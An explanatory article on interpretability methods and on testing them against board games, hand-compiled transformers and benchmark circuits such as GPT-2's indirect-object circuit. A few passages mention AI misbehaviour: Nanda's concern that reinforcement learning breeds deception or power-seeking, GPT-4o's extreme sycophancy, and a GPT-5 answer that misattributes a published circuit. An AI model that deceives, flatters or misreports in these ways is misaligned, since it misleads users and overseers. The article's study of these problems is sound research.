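# Testing Interpretability Methods on Games and Other Hard Domains

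## What interpretability methods claim, and what makes a domain hard to interpret

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained AI systems work. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain a system, or to present it, in terms a human can understand. Interpretability is needed because developers don't write the inner workings of a modern AI system by hand. They design a training process that produces the system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the result, and almost never do.

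An interpretability method uses a system's internals to explain what the system represents or how it computes an output. Testing a system from outside does not qualify, and neither does reading the reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer, which does not always match the process that produces the answer.

Researchers first showed that many of these methods work on tasks so simple that a person could guess the solution in advance, which leaves doubt about whether they work on harder ones. Some researchers now test the methods on board games, because a game can be difficult for the network and still easy for the researcher to check.

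### Networks, activations and features

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using adjustable constants called parameters, then applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples until the output scores well on some objective. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Internet text.

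Activations are the numbers a network computes at some internal point for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most current language models, every token has its own list of activations, and each layer adds to the values in that list. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is also a transformer and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). A researcher can therefore look up the activations for the f3 square after the tenth of the engine's 15 layers.

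A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "there is a knight on f3". Features often don't have their own neurons (single positions in the list of activations). For example, one neuron may respond to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the leading explanation, called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, and the directions for different features overlap slightly. A list of *n* numbers allows only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes some interference between features, which stays small as long as few of them occur at once.

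Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves define it strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of the activations as a feature and rely on experiments to determine whether it means anything.

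### The basic methods

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. To probe for a knight on f3, a researcher collects thousands of chess positions, labels each one by whether the knight is there, and trains a classifier on the network's activations for those positions. A probe can therefore find only properties that someone thought to label. The classifier is usually linear (a weighted sum with a cut-off), because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself from information that the network never combined.

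Ablation removes or overwrites a component and compares the network's outputs before and after. For example, GPT-2 usually completes the prompt "Yesterday, John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" with "John". Overwriting the output of one attention head (a part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens) may or may not change that answer. The replacement can be zeros, an average over many inputs, random noise or the value from another input. The choice matters because zeros can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal operation, where damage to the output is weak evidence of what the component normally does.

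Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In Bereska and Gavves's example, the researcher runs a language model on a prompt about the Colosseum and stores the activations, then runs it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, for which it answers "Paris". A third run repeats the Eiffel Tower prompt with one stored activation pasted in. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried the information about the location. The test detects only what differs between the two inputs, so it misses components that encode what the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. Researchers repeat the procedure over many components to identify a circuit, a subset of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour.

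A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *h*₁*f*₁ + *h*₂*f*₂ + *h*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a fixed direction, and each *h* is a non-negative number for how strongly that direction is active for this input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *h* values, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, so it can in principle separate features in superposition. People or language models then name the entries by looking at the inputs that activate them. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists entries such as "c-3 is empty" and "b-3 is legal" in a network that predicts legal moves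 in the board game Othello.

An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input through a few active features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes transcoders as learning to express the layer's nonlinear computation in a sparse form. In the Othello network, an SAE might reveal a feature for "c-3 is empty", while a transcoder might show that this feature and a few others make the layer output "c-3 is legal".

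The logit lens applies the network's output layer directly to activations from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, it might give a mixture of place names halfway through the network and a high probability for "Paris" near the end. The lens measures only an activation's direct effect on the output, so information that matters because later layers process it further can look like noise.

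### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use interpretability methods to support claims of very different strength: that a property is present in the activations, that the network uses it, or that they have found the full mechanism behind a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues illustrate these with refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline harmful requests.

If a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether the chatbot will refuse, that supports a claim of presence, meaning that refusal can be decoded from this layer. The layer may play no part in refusing, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. A probe can also pick up accidental correlations because activations contain so many numbers, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want probes tested on data of a different kind from the training data. They would use probes only to generate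 hypotheses about what the network uses.

Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention. If overwriting the activations at that layer changes how often the chatbot refuses, the layer can influence refusal, at least on the prompts tested. But the intervention may work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching what looked like the right direction for a known feature changed behaviour as expected. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace produced the same change, so the effect was not enough to identify the feature.

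Claiming to have found a full mechanism requires much more evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to name the variables inside the network and trace how they cause the behaviour. The explanation must also be local enough to inspect, consist of parts that combine, predict what the network does with untried inputs, and be testable by intervention. In practice, researchers check whether a proposed circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour (faithfulness), contains only the parts it needs (minimality) and includes all the parts that matter (completeness). A circuit can do well on these checks and still fail as an explanation. Networks contain backup components that take over when an ablation disables the main ones, so a set of components may be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary or unique. Sharkey and colleagues also cite work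 by Miller and colleagues in which a circuit approximated the network's average performance on a task well but its performance on individual inputs badly.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Lin and Liu looked for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal claim follows, and found none in ten hand-picked papers or in a further thirty. The larger audit adds little because its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally include such a section. The ten papers are better evidence, but they are too few to show how common the problem is.

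Ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer, would settle a disputed claim. Ground truth about a mechanism exists mainly where people built the mechanism themselves, for instance by compiling a short program into a network's parameters. Elsewhere, researchers have ground truth only about something less than the mechanism, and how much they can get varies widely between domains.

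### Four senses of "hard"

A domain can be hard to interpret because nobody knows the network's solution beforehand. Someone who can guess the solution knows which properties to probe for and which pairs of inputs to use for patching. The sentence about John and Mary has an easily stated rule, which is to find the name that appears only once, but no such rule exists for choosing a good move in Go. Even a simple task can have an unfamiliar solution. A child can learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder as on a clock face, but a small transformer trained on it used a Fourier transform, a way of rewriting numbers as combinations of waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this only in retrospect.

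A network can also be harder to interpret when it did not learn by imitating people. Reading a sample of Internet text gives a fair idea of what GPT-2 learned to do. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first trained on some 30 million positions from human expert games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned entirely by playing against itself, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, has a policy network that maps a position to probabilities over moves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* explains that this network learns to predict the result of a search through possible continuations, which ran to as many as 1,600 steps per move in training. Human concepts may or may not be well suited to describing what such a network computes.

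"Chess" and "Othello" can each refer to different tests, depending on how the model was trained. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used a chess model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, which makes it very different from a self-play engine. The paper's Othello model, usually called Othello-GPT, was trained on 20 million randomly generated legal games, so it did not learn to imitate human players or to play well.

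Superhuman performance also makes explanations harder to check, because no expert can reliably confirm that the reason given for a move is a good one. However, a network often reaches this level only when combined with search. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* appeared, was estimated in 2022 to play like a top-100 European player with its policy network alone, and to beat every human with a small amount of search. Interpretability studies usually examine the network without the search. The difficulty also arises outside games. Sharkey and colleagues cite a result that a language model one per cent the size of GPT-3 already outperforms people at predicting the next token.

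The last difficulty is that some domains require computing several steps ahead. In a Go pattern called the ladder, the attacker threatens to capture on every move and the defender has to extend, so the stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge or a stone that breaks the pattern. Whether to start a ladder depends on how it will end, many moves later. A network with a fixed number of layers might decide this with something like a search or with memorised rules of thumb, and its move looks the same in either case. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues that Leela Chess Zero does represent future moves internally. To support a claim like that, a researcher has to follow a process through the layers, not just decode one property at one point.

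### Where games are easier than language

Because games have exact rules, a researcher can compute the correct board for every activation and check an interpretation against it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that in Othello, a list of moves and the fixed rules determine one board at every step, although the network receives neither the rules nor the board. Karvonen and colleagues compiled a checklist of 768 such properties for chess (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. No comparable list exists for a language model, so they place board games between artificial data, where the researcher knows every feature, and natural language. They concede that a checklist reflects what the people who wrote it thought was worth including.

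The full state of a chess game is also visible, since it consists of the board and a few facts such as castling rights. The meaning of a sentence, by contrast, can depend on who is speaking, what happened earlier and what the reader already believes.

Strong engines can judge moves that no human can, but researchers should treat their judgments as expert opinion that is sometimes wrong. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the best Go programs are still some way from perfect play, and their known weak points include ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. More reliable judgments are available for small parts of Go and chess. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 Go problems, each about whether a group of stones can survive, for which a program has produced a complete proof of the best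 play. The best play is also proven in solved chess endgames.

Game networks are also small. Leela Zero's most capable version has 47 million parameters and Leela Chess Zero's policy network has about 109 million, compared with 117 million for the smallest GPT-2. Patching and ablation typically take one run of the network per component tested, so they need less compute on smaller networks. Even so, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* calls a general mechanistic understanding of Leela Zero almost certainly out of reach of the techniques available at the time.

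Language has a large advantage over games because almost anyone can read a model's text and judge whether it makes sense, while few people can judge a Go move. Games also provide only limited ground truth. Their rules determine what a correct internal board would contain, which helps test claims that a network represents the board, but not how the network builds that board or uses it.

### Eight domains compared

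Sokoban and protein models also come up often. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Protein models predict properties of a protein, such as its three-dimensional shape, from its sequence of chemical building blocks. In the table, "yes" always marks the condition that makes a domain harder to interpret.

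| Domain | Solution unknown beforehand | Not trained to imitate humans | Outperforms humans | Must compute several steps ahead | Ground truth available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Partly: easy task, unexpected method | Yes | No | No | Correct answer for every input |
| Narrow sentence task in GPT-2 | No | No | No | No | Correct name for every sentence |
| Othello (Othello-GPT) | Partly: rules known, network's method not | Yes (random legal games) | No | No, only the next legal move | Exact board and legal moves |
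| Chess (Leela Chess Zero) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with search | Yes | Exact board, engine verdicts, solved endgames |
| Go (Leela Zero, KataGo) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with search | Yes | Exact board, fallible engine verdicts, some solved problems |
| Sokoban | Yes | Yes, if trained by trial and error | Not in general | Yes | Exact grid; any proposed solution can be replayed |
| Protein models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No moves to plan | Laboratory measurements of the protein |
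| Frontier language model | Yes | Partly: human text first, then other training | On some tasks | Often | Correct answers on some tasks; no list of features |

Chess and Go are hard in all four senses, but the exact state of the board is known, which explains much of their appeal as tests. Protein models have no such reference. Sharkey and colleagues observe that people cannot predict a protein's structure from its sequence at all, and although laboratory measurements can confirm a predicted structure, they don't show which intermediate concepts a network should contain. To have a known answer inside a frontier language model, researchers usually have to train a copy of the model to have a particular hidden behaviour.

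## Why success on simple tasks may not carry over

In the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a twelve-part series of posts from 2023, the MIT AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticised interpretability researchers for relying on easy tasks. He argued that they chose tasks on which their methods were likely to work and whose solutions were easy to guess, so the studies never tested whether a method helps people find less obvious solutions. He also argued that each explanation took too much expert labour for the approach to scale to large networks.

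Casper thought the research was valuable and found several of the explanations convincing for the tasks studied. But he doubted that these explanations are relevant to dangerous failures in advanced AI systems, because he did not expect such failures to have trivial causes.

### The indirect-object circuit

One of his examples was *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes short prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the network gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The main score was the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability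 to the wrong one's. It averaged 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

A person could solve these sentences in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in the network, carries out these steps. They found it by working backwards from the output with a variant of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along one chosen route through the network, and measured how far the logit difference fell. A few heads in the late layers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output, had a large direct effect on the answer. They then looked for what makes these copying heads attend to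 Mary, and found four heads that reduce their attention to the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition.

When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the network's logit difference. It did less well on completeness. Disabling all the main copying heads at once reduced the network's logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues added these backup heads to the circuit, then removed the same sets of heads from both the circuit and the whole network and compared the results. The two behaved alike when the sets were chosen at random or by type, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the network's original logit difference.

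A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the whole network's score, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Only the removal tests showed that the smaller circuit was missing parts.

Casper complained that papers like this one did not explain how the researchers had selected their task, so they may have tried several and kept the one that worked. He gave no evidence that Wang and colleagues did so. They briefly explain that they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". That reason supports Casper's complaint, since a method for finding simple algorithms is most likely to succeed where researchers already know that one exists. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the same task partly for convenience, because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and there is a published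 circuit to compare with.

### Where the three-step rule fails

Casper tested the rule on a different prompt for the network to complete: "Alice reminded Bob that it was Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wanted roller skates ...". The three-step rule discards Bob and Charlie because each occurs twice, so it outputs "Alice". The correct answer is "Charlie", and Casper reported that GPT-2 small gets it right.

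Casper's sentence shows that the three steps are not a general account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, though it does not refute the circuit on the templates that Wang and colleagues used. Either the network uses other components for sentences like this one, or the 26 heads do something more flexible than the rule describes.

Wang and colleagues had already used the rule to predict that repeating the right name as well should cause errors, if the network relies on detecting repetition. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the network ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John again instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not explain the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

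Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on sentences of this kind and compared its logit difference with the whole network's on 200 prompts of each type.

| Prompt | Whole network | Published circuit | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right name occurs once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
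| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The three-step rule has no answer when both names occur twice, yet the network still favours the right one, giving it about 89% of the total probability it assigns to the two names. The circuit does even better, which a faithful circuit should not do. Nainani and colleagues traced its high score to the ablation. In the original sentences only John's name repeats, so the circuit includes the connections that detect John's second mention but not the matching connections for Mary. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes the signal that Mary's name repeats. The circuit therefore always suppresses John and gets the answer right, while the whole network detects both repetitions and gives the right name less probability.

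Nainani and colleagues then used the original method to search for new circuits on the modified sentences. The new circuits contain all 26 of the original heads and add 10 connections for the sentences with two mentions and 20 for those with three. These circuits reach about 77% of the network's logit difference. So the published circuit carried over to nearby sentences better than the published rule did. The rule also leaves out the order of the names. When both names are repeated, the network does better if the right name comes first, and they found an early head that attends mainly to whichever name appeared first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which traces circuits through SAE features, reports subtle differences even on the original task between sentences that open with "Mary and John" and those that open with "John and Mary".

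These variants all stay close to the original templates. Casper's sentence has three names, and solving it requires connecting Charlie's wish with Bob's gift, so the good results on repeated names do not show how the network handles it.

### Forming the hypothesis

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper divides explaining a network into forming a hypothesis about its mechanism and testing that hypothesis. He suggests that testing may be manageable and that forming the hypothesis is the hard part. He compares forming the hypothesis to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples or descriptions, which has scaled poorly to large problems. Explaining a neural network should be harder still, because even translating between Java and Python, which people can read, is only partly automatic.

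On a simple task, the researcher does this step without help. Casper adds that nobody needs deep learning for a task a person can easily program, so the networks worth explaining are those whose solutions people cannot write down.

This criticism is a little too strong for the indirect-object study. Wang and colleagues chose the task with a simple grammatical rule in mind, which was to pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The circuit they found instead detects repeated names. The two rules agree on the original templates but disagree when both names occur twice, so the study taught them something they had not assumed. The transformer that learned modular addition with a Fourier transform is a clearer case, since the researchers did not expect that method. Still, in both cases the researchers could guess which quantities mattered and which pairs of inputs to compare.

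The analysis also took considerable work. Wang and colleagues ran separate experiments for each type of attention head, and they left the network's other main component, its feed-forward layers, largely unexplained. Disabling any one of those layers after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the network unable to do the task. The researchers also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads driving the answer do not attend to either name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

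Casper concluded that researchers should focus on generating hypotheses automatically. A reader of the series thought this too strict and proposed a looser goal, in which people still contribute but human work grows far more slowly than the network. Researchers have since built AI agents that do interpretability work, and the indirect-object task has become a poor way to test them because the answer is public and an agent may remember the circuit rather than find it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 response that lists particular heads in the circuit and what they do. The response credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

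### How much a successful test should count

Sharkey and colleagues warn that tests on simple, favourable cases reward methods that do well only in the best case. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list cherry-picking among the field's common pitfalls, citing Casper. They recommend evaluating a method on random samples or on all the data, and reporting where it fails. They also point to two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism, both of which a third paper later found partly right.

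Probes find correlations, and interventions produce effects. Joshi and colleagues add a stronger kind of evidence, counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened on a particular input if an activation had been different. Researchers' interpretations often require counterfactual evidence, but common methods typically do not supply it. An SAE that reconstructs activations well gives one sparse description of them, but others may work equally well. A written label for a feature may predict when the feature is active without showing that the network uses the feature, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such labels scored well even on random structure. An ablation shows an effect only on the prompts tested, so the indirect-object experiments support a claim about how GPT-2 small handles the 15 templates, but not about how it handles Casper's sentence.

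An example with invented numbers shows how much the difficulty of a test can matter. If 100 of 200 methods are sound, meaning their explanations would be right on the systems researchers care about, then a method picked at random has a 50% chance of being sound. If 95 of the sound methods and 80 of the unsound ones pass an easy test, a pass raises that chance only to 95 out of 175, or 54%. If 60 sound methods and 10 unsound ones pass a hard test, a pass raises it to 60 out of 70, or 86%.

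| Invented test | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Failure, unlike success, is more informative on the easy test. Only 5 sound methods fail it, compared with 20 unsound ones, so a failure lowers confidence that a method is sound to 20%. A failure on the hard test lowers it only to 31%, because 40 of the sound methods fail too. This makes easy tests good for rejecting methods and hard tests good for supporting them.

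With these numbers, a method would need to pass eleven independent easy tests to gain as much support as it would from passing the hard test once. In practice the easy tests would not be independent, because an unsound method that passes one because the task is simple will probably pass the next for the same reason.

Cherry-picking removes even this small gain. Suppose a researcher tries each method on three easy tasks and publishes if it works on at least one. If the results are independent, about 99% of unsound methods and almost all sound ones get published, so publication leaves confidence in a method at 50%. Doing the same with three hard tests gives 78%, which is lower than 86% but still informative.

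The hard test is informative only because few unsound methods pass it, and difficulty alone does not ensure that. If researchers have no firm way to check an explanation of a chess engine, they may count a plausible story as a success. If 50% of unsound methods passed the hard test instead of 10%, a pass would give 55% confidence that a method is sound, about the same as a pass on the easy test. Games are attractive here because their rules allow a firm check on at least some claims about a difficult network.

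### Replies to the critique

A reader who commented on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* objected that, in other sciences, toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. In genetics, for example, much of what researchers learned about inheritance from fruit flies also holds for people. Wang and colleagues similarly compare their narrow study to the model organisms of biology. Casper accepted the general point but thought the analogy incomplete. Flies and people inherit genes in much the same way, but writing a simple program by hand may teach little about how to write a complicated one automatically. He added that, after about six years of research on circuits, he saw no clear trend towards tools that compete with other methods.

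Induction heads are some evidence that findings from simple settings do carry over. These attention heads detect when a token has appeared before and help predict whatever followed it the first time. Researchers described them in detail in small transformers, and Wang and colleagues then found them in GPT-2 small, where they mostly signal the position of the repeated name. Because they do a different job in the larger network, a researcher who had assumed the original function would have misread them.

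Exploratory work also needs cases that researchers can finish. Casper agrees, and told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he wanted a mix of basic science and engineering applications. He objected to the proportions because he thought basic work took up most of the effort.

Failures on hard tasks are also difficult to diagnose. When a method fails to explain a Go network's move, the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer, probed for the wrong concept or used too small an SAE. The network may also have no reason that a person could state briefly. A task with a known answer lets the researcher find the step that went wrong, which is why some researchers build small networks around a mechanism they have chosen.

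A widely shared simple task can help prevent cherry-picking, and it can be a demanding test of a claim that wasn't designed around it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how networks seem to repair themselves after ablation, first tests its proposed law on components that the researchers selected. It then tests the law on the indirect-object circuit because other people had chosen the model, task and components. The published circuit also divides the heads into groups for which the law makes different predictions, so the test could have contradicted the law.

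In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) of Stanford University disputes the view that large networks are too complex to explain. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it gives no grounds for expecting any particular method to scale. Potts also answers the complaint that interpretability has improved nothing. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

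Potts concedes more to the sceptics on safety. In August 2025 he could not point to a success story there, and he noted that, as far as the public knows, developers had discovered and fixed extreme sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in OpenAI's GPT-4o by studying its behaviour. Lan and colleagues have since listed detecting hallucinations and auditing AI systems among the field's practical contributions. Potts also wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method, so he and Casper largely agree on the choice of tasks.

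### Nanda's case for reinforcement-learning agents

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has argued for studying a harder target, agents trained with reinforcement learning. These systems learn by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Nanda wanted to know whether they model their environment or rely on many rules of thumb, and whether they reason explicitly about their future actions. He also wanted to find out which lessons from other networks would carry over, and whether anyone could reverse-engineer these agents at all.

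He was motivated partly by safety. He expected highly capable AI to involve a lot of reinforcement learning, and worried that training systems to find creative ways of earning reward was especially likely to produce dangerous behaviour, such as deception or seeking power. Much of the discussion of these risks was speculative or relied on outward behaviour. Looking inside an agent might show whether it represents a goal and forms plans.

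Nanda expected agents to be harder to explain than ordinary networks, although he noted that his expertise was in language models. Agents are still neural networks, so he thought the same techniques should work to some degree. But their training is more complicated, because whether an action is good depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A multi-step plan works only if the agent already knows how to carry out the later steps.

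He advised starting small, with a short list of possible actions and a task where the current state contains everything the agent needs. He warned against making the task too simple, since an agent that memorises a fixed series of moves leaves nothing interesting to explain. He also suggested looking for two nearly identical situations in which the agent acts differently, so that patching can isolate the cause. His suggested targets included open-source chess and Go engines.

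In 2025 Nanda's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes their turn towards proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for safety problems in current models. Nanda considers SAEs useful for suggesting hypotheses, but finds that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. This is close to Casper's distinction between forming a hypothesis and testing one.

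Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real problem. They cite probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed. The objection applies equally to board games, where a probe that reads the position correctly in ordinary games may rely on a shortcut that fails in unusual ones.

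## Tests on small networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check an interpretability method's findings directly if they test it on a network built around a mechanism they chose. They can build one by compiling a program into the network's parameters, or by training a network to follow a program. Training a network on data generated by a known rule is easier, but the rule is a less reliable reference because the network may solve the task in some other way.

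### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Another selects certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

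Their running example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler proceeds in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per instruction.
2. It works out which values each node can take.
3. It turns each node into a feed-forward block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
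4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It joins the parts and gives every variable its own directions in the activations, perpendicular to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks to get the fraction of "x" tokens. Of each token's 14 activations, 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Because this mechanism is known, a method that reports a different one is wrong.

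The drawback is that compiled weights are much cleaner than learned ones. Most of them are zero, and no features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, keeping the other weights fixed. The network that counts "x" still worked when compressed from 14 dimensions to 6, and it dropped the features for the irrelevant letters.

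A program that sorts numbers was a less reliable answer key. It finds each number's target position by counting how many numbers are no larger, then moves the number there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network (1 would mean they point the same way). It seemed to store the target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network has a separate on/off entry for each position. Even this limited training had moved the network away from the program. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

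### Training a network to follow a program

To make their test networks realistic, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers for *InterpBench*, 85 on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The programs perform tasks such as flagging spam by keyword or removing consecutive duplicates.

The researchers use activation patching to train the transformer. They first assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head. They then take two inputs, say "xacx" and "aaca", and run the program on "xacx" with one step's values replaced by those from "aaca". If that step marks each "x", the program now outputs 0 everywhere. They patch the assigned component in the same way and penalise the transformer unless it also outputs 0 everywhere.

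An earlier version of this training did not constrain the unassigned components, and some of them affected the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output caused by patching an unassigned component. They trained the 16 networks used in their main tests until both kinds of patching gave the intended result on all held-out inputs.

The networks look fairly similar to ordinarily trained ones. Gupta and colleagues used a circuit-finding method to reject components, ablated those components and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracies correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's networks.

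But the known circuit is a reliable answer key mainly for the kind of intervention used in training. When the researchers instead overwrote components with zeros, many components outside the circuit affected the output. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Overwriting everything outside the circuit at once with average values left the spam network's accuracy at 100%, but moved every output of the "x"-counting network by at least 0.05. Some of these effects may come from the unusual internal states that any drastic ablation can create.

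### Scoring circuit-finding methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each connection and discarding those with little effect. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many, and an edge version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all connections at once from gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an activation would change the output. A variant of EAP uses integrated gradients to smooth those estimates.

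The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. The table compares ACDC with each other method. The last column gives the probability that a score drawn from ACDC's results is higher than one drawn from the other method's, so 0.5 means neither method tends to score higher.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
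|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both forms of subnetwork probing. Its advantage over the edge version is statistically significant, but the effect size of 0.54 is below their own threshold for a small effect. A safer conclusion is that three methods did about equally well and plain EAP did badly.

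Earlier researchers had compared ACDC and subnetwork probing on circuits that people found by hand, and could not tell which method was better. Hand-found circuits are a poor standard for judging these methods. Gupta and colleagues patched components of GPT-2 small and found that those inside the published indirect-object circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for those outside. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The comparison excluded the first feed-forward layer, which has a very large effect but which the original study did not analyse.

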